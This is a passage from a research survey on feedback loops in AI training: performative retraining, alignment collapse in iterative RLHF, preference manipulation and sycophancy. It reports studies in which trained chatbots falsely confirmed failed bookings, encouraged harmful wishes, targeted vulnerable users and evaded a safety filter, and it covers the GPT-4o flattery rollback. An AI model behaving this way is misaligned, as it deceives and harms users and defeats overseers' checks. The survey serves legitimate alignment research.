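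They show with a simple example that a stable policy and the best policy can differ. In a support-assistant version of the example, the assistant can either explain how a fix works or just give the fix. Explanations take time, but customers who have had more of them make better use of quick fixes. If the assistant explains a share $\theta$ of the time, an explanation earns $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and a quick fix earns $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. Never explaining is stable and earns 0.5. Explaining a quarter of the time earns 0.525 on average, the highest possible. Retraining won't find this policy because the quick fix earns more at every $\theta$ above zero, so retraining switches to it completely.

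Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few contexts and actions. With $S$ contexts, a discount factor $\gamma$, and sensitivities $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_T$ of the rewards and of users' responses, the penalty's strength must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\kappa_r + 5S\kappa_T)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

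For ten contexts, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa_r = 0.01$ and $\kappa_T = 0.001$, this comes to about 266,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with a penalty of that size the reward would have almost no effect on the policy. Retraining may well converge with a much weaker penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A language model also has far more than ten contexts.

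Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy rather than a stable one. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies and measures how well each does in the environment it produces. Suppose the support assistant currently explains 10% of the time. Deploying a version that explains 5% of the time would earn 0.509, and one that explains 15% would earn 0.521, so the assistant should explain more. But in the current data, quick fixes earn 0.52 and explanations 0.48, so retraining on that data would make the assistant stop explaining. When there are many possible actions, the algorithm compares policies in many random directions, estimates the slope from the differences and takes a small step.

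This takes many policy evaluations. The number grows roughly with the fourth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. With real users, each evaluation would mean deploying a trial policy and waiting for people to adapt to it.

Chen and Huang guarantee convergence only if a bonus for varied behaviour outweighs the environment's response to the policy. Without the bonus, small steps may not reach a better policy. Suppose the assistant in the earlier table begins to ask questions 10% of the time and a tenth of customers get used to them. The solve rate falls from 60% to about 59%, so a local search would go back to guessing. Chen and Huang tested their algorithm in a simulation, where it found better policies than repeated retraining did.

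### When a policy trains its own judge

In iterative RLHF, developers alternate between training the policy against a reward model and retraining the reward model on the policy's new replies. Retraining is supposed to correct the reward model where the policy has exploited it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can fail because, by the time the reward model scores one kind of overrated reply correctly, the policy may be producing another. They call it *alignment collapse* when the loop keeps reinforcing the reward model's errors in this way.

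They analyse the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing replies. The reward model follows by adopting the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the labels on those replies. The policy's objective is $J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, its expected reward minus the usual KL penalty. This depends on $\theta$ both directly and through the reward model, so the gradient has two terms:

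$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary training uses only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, as if the reward model were fixed. It omits the term that measures how a change in the policy's replies would alter the retrained reward model and, through it, the policy's reward.

Including it is equivalent to training on an adjusted reward,

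$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

The *influence function* $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when the reply gets slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing those parameters would most increase the average score of the policy's replies.

Calculating the influence function exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter. The practical method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), considers only how training on a reply would change that reply's own score. If the reward model learns by squared error and the reply's true value is $U$, the adjustment is proportional to

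$$-(r - U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2.$$

The adjustment lowers the scores of overrated replies and raises those of underrated ones. Suppose a bluff scores 0.9 but has a true value of 0.4, while an honest answer has a score and true value of 0.7. If the squared gradient is 1 for both and the adjustment has a weight of 0.5, the bluff's score drops to 0.65, below the honest answer's unchanged 0.7.

It isn't obvious that a policy should take account of its effect on the reward model that scores it. The full term favours any reply that raises the retrained reward model's scores. If confident but wrong answers fool the raters, producing more of them can raise the scores of similar answers and so increase the policy's reward. FPO reduces this incentive by ignoring a reply's effects on the scores of other replies. But if the raters overvalue a reply, FPO will still favour it, because it will treat the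 reply as underrated.

The true value is usually unknown, so a *lookahead* version estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a reply's score, the score was probably too high, and the method lowers it further.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO on a policy that chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true value had a single peak. A small neural network learned to score the points from the 50 most recent examples. Ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO, which had access to the true values, reached it. But ordinary training also did well when the network was larger or could train on all past examples. The drift seems to have come largely from a scoring network that was too simple or trained on too few past examples, and a developer could fix either problem without FPO.

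In their language-model experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight candidate replies to each of 500 prompts. The policy learned to imitate the highest-scoring candidate or, with FPO, the one with the highest adjusted score. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the preferences that trained the reward model. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

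| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the frozen model's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version of FPO could query the frozen model on all eight candidates, while ordinary training got a label only for the one it chose. A fairer comparison would have let ordinary training use the extra labels to improve its reward model. Lookahead FPO did not have this advantage, but its gain is small and comes from a single training run. Its estimate of the reward model's error had the correct direction for 92.7% of candidates.

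The preferences were also unlike a person's, since the frozen model rated replies by the probability it assigned to their text. Because the comparison didn't include the untrained model, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary iterative training made the model worse. The theory plausibly explains how collapse could happen, and the small simulation shows that it can, but there is still little evidence of it in language models.

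### How well the assumptions fit language models

The convergence proof of Perdomo and colleagues and the derivation of FPO both assume a loss with a single, sharply curved minimum, which large neural networks don't have. Gauthier and colleagues found that the assumption failed at all 81 points they checked in their ten-dimensional simulation. FPO's simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as a more exact one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so the method may work even where the proof doesn't apply. Hardt avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every context separately. A real language model uses the same parameters for every context, so correcting one kind of reply can make another worse.

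Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model always produces the same data, but users remember earlier models. For example, when the support assistant switches from guessing to asking, the solve rate is 50% at first and 80% later. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments. The extended result still requires a no-regret algorithm, and nobody can guarantee that ordinary training of a large network is one.

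The analysis of iterative RLHF keeps the prompts fixed, so it covers how a policy's replies change its reward model but not how they change later turns or the questions people bring. None of these works estimates $b$ for a deployed chatbot, so we can't tell from them whether $b$ for a particular product is closer to 0.1 or 1.2.

### Old data and outside data

Data that the model has not shaped can keep it from drifting further with each round of retraining. Hardt considers a language model that repeatedly trains on a mixture of real text and text from its previous version. If a share $s$ of each training set is real, every round multiplies the gap between the model and the real distribution by $1-s$. With 10% real text, about half the gap is gone after seven rounds.

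Correction is much slower if the developer also keeps all the old text, because the early models' mistakes stay in the training data. When each round adds 10% real and 90% generated text to a growing pool, the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it requires increasing the number of rounds about a thousandfold.

Keeping all past data helped in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation because the data were outputs with correct scores, and those scores stay correct over time. But a model trained to imitate text picks up the faults of whatever produced it. Developers therefore have more reason to keep old comparisons than old replies for imitation, provided that people would still make the same choices in those comparisons.

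Imitating a model's own outputs can remove variety even when people do the selecting. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which users pick a favourite from several outputs and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Suppose a model writes formal and casual replies equally often, and users who see one of each prefer the formal one 60% of the time. If users choose between two random replies each time, formal replies make up 55% of the next model's output, 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. If a fifth of every training set comes from a fixed collection with equal numbers of formal and casual replies, formal replies settle at 68%.

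In the mathematical model of Wei and colleagues, users' tastes also drift towards what the system produces. An output with a large enough initial lead takes over completely if there is no outside data. With a large enough share of outside data, the system reaches the same long-run mixture from any starting point.

### Holdouts, logs and update size

A developer can measure feedback by keeping a random group of users on a fixed older model for several months. If outcomes change by the same amount for everyone, the cause is probably outside the system. For the video that became topical, watch time in the fixed group would rise by 0.05. Subtracting this from the second update of 0.23 leaves 0.18, which gives the correct feedback strength of 0.9.

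The developer should assign people rather than single conversations, because habits form over many conversations. Another group could use a question-asking assistant for long enough to get used to it, which would reveal the 80% solve rate that a two-week trial misses. When users learn from one another, as colleagues do, assigning whole workplaces is better.

Even a careful trial may not predict what happens after full release. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a worst case in which people in the trial behave as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. Its error bounds widen as predictions change more people's behaviour, which the paper illustrates with German employment records. A developer should therefore record how many trial users changed their behaviour, where this can be observed, as well as whether outcomes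 improved.

Every stored conversation should include the model's version and the probability of each recorded decision the model made. The version lets a developer compare data from before and after an update, and the probabilities allow propensity weighting. If the system generates several replies and shows one, the log should include the others and the rule for choosing between them. Weighting also needs coverage, so the system has to keep randomising some decisions after launch.

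Small updates keep each new model close to the one that produced its data, but they don't cure strong feedback. If the video site penalises departures from its *previous* predictions with strength $\lambda$, the factor per round becomes $(b+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effect depends on the kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Factor with full updates | Factor with smaller updates | Result of smaller updates |
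|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, self-fulfilling ($b = 0.9$) | 0.90 | 0.93 | Converges more slowly |
| Strong, self-fulfilling ($b = 1.2$) | 1.20 | 1.13 | Still diverges, but more slowly |
| Strong, self-defeating ($b = -1.2$) | −1.20 | −0.47 | Growing swings die out |

Smaller updates therefore help when people react against predictions, as drivers do. When predictions are self-fulfilling, smaller updates mainly give a developer more time to notice a problem.

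The time between updates also affects what a developer can measure. Composer's five-hour training cycle is probably too short for programmers to change how they work, so comparing successive versions would measure only their immediate reactions. A team that retrains this often should also compare versions released weeks apart.

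## When the learner changes the people whose preferences it learns

A holdout group can show that an assistant's users have come to rate its replies differently from other people, but not why. The assistant may have taught its users something, changed what they want, or found a way to get better ratings without doing either.

### Three changes that produce the same labels

Suppose an assistant gives advice on savings. In January, 40% of its users prefer a reply that recommends shares in one company to a reply that recommends a broad fund. By March, 60% do. This could have happened in several ways:

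- The assistant explained something true about the shares that users hadn't known.
- Users came to enjoy taking risks.
- The assistant reported gains that the shares never made. Users still want safe savings and wrongly think they are getting them.

In all three cases, a Bradley–Terry model gives the fund a lead of 0.41 in January and the shares a lead of 0.41 in March. The labels are identical across the cases, so collecting more of them would make the estimates more precise without distinguishing the cases. A developer should train on the March labels if users learned something true, but not if the assistant lied. If users came to enjoy risk, the right choice depends on how that happened and whose view of the change counts.

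In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Ratings may not reflect that difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that was free to lie. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it changed beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it. Training on these ratings would have rewarded misinformation. Later corrections reversed the effect on beliefs, so asking people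 again after a correction provides evidence missing from the original ratings.

### A decision process in which the rater changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes the problem as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It uses the family of reward functions $R_\theta$ from the opening section, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state. This includes anything in the person's mind that affects their judgments, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences. An action can change both the situation $s$ and the cognitive state $\theta$:

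$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each reward function can judge any event, including one that happened when the person was in a different state. Someone who has quit smoking can judge the cigarettes they enjoyed last year. The developer therefore has to decide which $\theta$ should judge each step. Three natural choices are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

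These can select three different policies. In an invented example, a news assistant sends a reader the same kind of weekly digest for three weeks. The reader starts used to neutral news and would rate a neutral digest 2, an opinionated one 0 and an outraged one −6. After one week, the reader's taste adapts to whatever the assistant sends. A reader used to opinion rates the opinionated digest 4, and one used to outrage rates the outraged digest 6.

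| Digest | Total by initial taste | Total by taste at the time | Total by final taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 + 2 + 2 = **6** | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Opinionated | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 4 + 4 = **8** | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Outraged | −6 − 6 − 6 = −18 | −6 + 6 + 6 = 6 | 6 + 6 + 6 = **18** |

The table also assumes that a 6 from a reader accustomed to outrage means the same as a 6 from anyone else. Comparisons can't establish this, because a person makes each one in a single cognitive state. Each state therefore has its own unknown offset, like the offset $f(x)$ for each prompt. If we add 3 to every rating given by the reader accustomed to outrage, that reader's comparisons stay the same, but the outraged digest's total, scored by taste at the time, rises from 6 to 12 and exceeds the opinionated digest's total.

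Even exact and comparable ratings wouldn't settle which digest is right. Carroll and colleagues describe two cases and give them the same ratings. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, though she would welcome nudges once she had more energy. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but any formula that uses only the ratings must treat them alike.

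### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows each one applied to the digest example, assuming the reader would get neutral news without the assistant.

| Objective | Digest it selects | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Neutral | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Current preferences | Opinionated | Rewards making people easier to please |
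| Final preferences | Outraged | Ignores objections people had before the system changed them |
| Preferences as they would have developed without the system | Neutral | Gives no credit for helping people develop further |
| Current preferences, with no influence on preferences allowed | Neutral | Can rule out almost everything, including teaching |
| Current preferences, one step at a time | Neutral | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
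| One privileged set of preferences | Depends on the set | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
| Improvement by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Neutral | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Under five of the eight objectives, the learner chooses neutral news, which looks sensible here. But if the same numbers described an exercise programme, a learner with any of those five objectives would never encourage anyone to start.

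Judging by initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. An assistant that considers only one step at a time also pushes him into poetry.

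Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examine either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. Their examples are small and use numbers they chose, so the examples prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

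According to their analysis, reinforcement learning for recommenders is closest to using current preferences, since each click reflects the user's taste at the time. Standard RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected them.

### How far ahead the system plans

In the digest example, judging by taste at the time favours neutral news if the assistant plans for one week, the opinionated digest if it plans for three, and outrage if it plans for five or more. With a longer horizon, more weeks of higher ratings offset the bad first week.

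Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. A system that maximises current reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change if the person's long-run average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

Short horizons can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the site later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers ratings, but it makes the harmful influence worse when people come to like what changed them. In that case the result can also be performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the new ratings leaves the system unchanged.

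### Recommenders and users who resist

A system that plans only a short way ahead may still come to act in ways that improve its later results. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and warn that a change in the training procedure can reveal it. Suppose a company trains ten recommenders that each consider only the next click, then keeps whichever predicts most accurately after three months. This selection can favour a recommender that happened to make its users more predictable, even though none of the ten planned to.

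*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), also led by Carroll, tries to measure and discourage such changes. A model infers simulated users' preferences from their past choices and learns how recommendations alter those preferences. This method assumes that the rule linking preferences to choices is known. The table shows one recommender's scores with and without a penalty for shifting preferences, when the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences.

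| Preferences used as the judge | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty would score higher on engagement, but its recommendations were worth almost nothing by users' initial preferences. In practice, a developer has only estimates of those preferences. The estimated score for the unpenalised recommender was too high, at 1.28, but still well below the penalised one's 5.57. The method can therefore rank recommenders despite errors in the estimates, at least when users behave as it assumes. The penalty also discourages welcome changes, such as a listener's growing taste for unfamiliar music.

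Users may protect themselves too. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent an opinion as a number $x$ between −1 and 1. Each click moves it according to

$$x_{k} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u,$$

where $x_0$ is the person's original opinion and $u$ is the position of the recommended content. Without a click, the content drops out and the opinion moves back towards $x_0$. Take $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.2$, a person who starts at −1 and a site that always recommends content at +1. If the person clicks every time, their opinion settles at 0. If they then stop clicking, it returns to −0.67, −0.89 and −0.96 over the next three steps.

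People in the model can also cut back only when they notice that their opinion has moved too far. This keeps the long-run drift within a limit they choose, but they get less of the content they enjoy. In a follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people also absorb opinions from friends who keep clicking. Cutting back still limits the drift, and the site earns more from users who don't cut back.

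Both models assume that people return to their original opinion when they stop clicking and can tell how far they have moved from it. If real users behaved this way, preference data would be further biased, because people who resist influence would leave fewer clicks for the system to learn from.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

An early experiment with language models showed how little training it can take to produce manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In each round it talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and then trained on those ratings with KTO, which learns from replies individually marked good or bad. There were four settings:

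| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Hearing no mention of the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
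| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The false booking confirmation changes only the rating, because the user still wants a ticket and doesn't have one. The therapy-style replies mostly exploit a wish the user already has, whereas the advice can change what an undecided person chooses.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward harmful replies. Those users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

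Averages can hide this pattern. If the 2% approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time, switching only them from sound advice to harmful encouragement raises overall approval by 1.4 points. A developer comparing average ratings would see a small improvement.

The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safer. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

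Language models supplied all the feedback, and real people might not reward such replies. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, but they argue that the feedback needs to be realistic only for a small minority, since 2% was enough. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such a model on real people would be costly and possibly unethical, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human raters in lower-stakes tasks.

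This reply is convincing about how many vulnerable users there must be, but less so about how consistently they would reward harm. A simulated user follows the same instructions every time, while a real one may leave no rating, or may be grateful for good advice one day and resent it the next. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a consistent pattern of rewarding harm, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback contains one.

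### The GPT-4o rollback

Within months, a deployed product had a related problem. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update over April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI's later account, the new reward from users' ratings, along with the other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

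The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. If training has taught a model to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattery, a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings will make the flattery look like an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when trial results are good.

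Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences will increase agreement with users' false beliefs. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a reply endorses the false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. For the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the change in the probability of agreeing is

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A(x,y),\ e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

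Training therefore increases agreement when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the reference model's high-reward replies. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the agreement rate to 29%. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.25$, training raises it to 65%. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, the rate would fall to 13% with $\beta = 1$.

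To test whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each of many prompts containing a mistaken belief. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then generated new replies and picked the highest-scoring one. Picking from more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the reward causes the drift, and the drift requires no change in what users want.

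They also derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising, a penalty subtracted from the reward of agreeing replies. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.5. They haven't tested this correction in full training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. A policy might learn to evade that detection.

### How much do chatbots change people?

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people discuss an issue with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in conversations about British policy that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI was more persuasive,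 and in a separate test it also persuaded people to donate more real money to charity. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the AI's lead over elite debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points, but finds no evidence of similar effects outside studies.

A field experiment suggests one reason for that gap. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

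This is the best evidence here on covert influence in ordinary use, and it makes large accidental shifts in political opinion seem unlikely. It is less informative about preference learning in general. The subject had to come up naturally, so some people may have seen few of the arguments. The chatbot also argued for a set position, whereas training on ratings can favour any habit that earns approval, including agreeing with people.

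Attitudes towards the assistant itself may shift more easily. In the four-week study described in the opening section, the share of people who would choose an AI for personal matters rose by almost 12 percentage points among those who had discussed personal topics with one. Such a change is directly relevant to how people rate an assistant, even if their politics stay the same.

### Better feedback and what it costs

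Delaying ratings, for example by asking users a week later whether the advice helped, would expose a false booking confirmation, because by then the customer would know there was no ticket. It would also give the effects of short-lived flattery time to wear off. However, training would be slower and fewer users would answer. If only one user in ten replies, the developer has to contact ten people for each rating it needs, and those who had a bad experience may have left. A delayed rating also reflects what the user wants at the time they give it, so if the assistant has changed their preferences, asking later moves the developer closer to judging by final preferences.

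A developer can keep a holdout group that uses an older assistant or none, and ask both this group and the current assistant's users to compare the same fixed pairs of replies every month. If the groups' answers diverge, the assistant has probably changed either what its users know or what they want. The developer can then give the holdout group the true information that users got from the assistant. If the holdout group's answers move to match the users', the information explains the change. The developer should also correct any false claims the assistant made to its users and ask them again. If their answers return to their old level, the changed answers probably rested on those claims. A gap that remains after both steps suggests that what users want has changed, though it doesn't show whether the change was good for them.

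The main drawback is the number of people needed. Detecting a shift from 50% to 51% with 80% probability takes about 39,000 people per group, while a shift from 50% to 71% takes about 80. Asking the same people before and after reduces these numbers. The comparison group must also go without improvements for months, and its members may still hear about the new assistant from friends.

**Raters outside the conversation.** An independent rater who reads the transcript hasn't spent weeks with the assistant. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only manipulation that works on raters in general. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold the mistaken beliefs in those prompts. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly in their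 framework.

Outside raters cost money, and users have to let strangers read their conversations. The raters may misjudge what a user needed, and they can overlook subtle manipulation, as GPT-4o-mini did in the booking setting. Raters also need records that the user couldn't see, such as the booking tool's error message, or the lie that fooled the user may fool them too.

Users' ratings can still help a developer decide which conversations to send to outside raters. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but in the booking experiment, simulated users also tended to give one when the assistant honestly reported an error. An outside rater with the tool's records can tell whether the assistant was at fault before the developer uses the rating as a reward.
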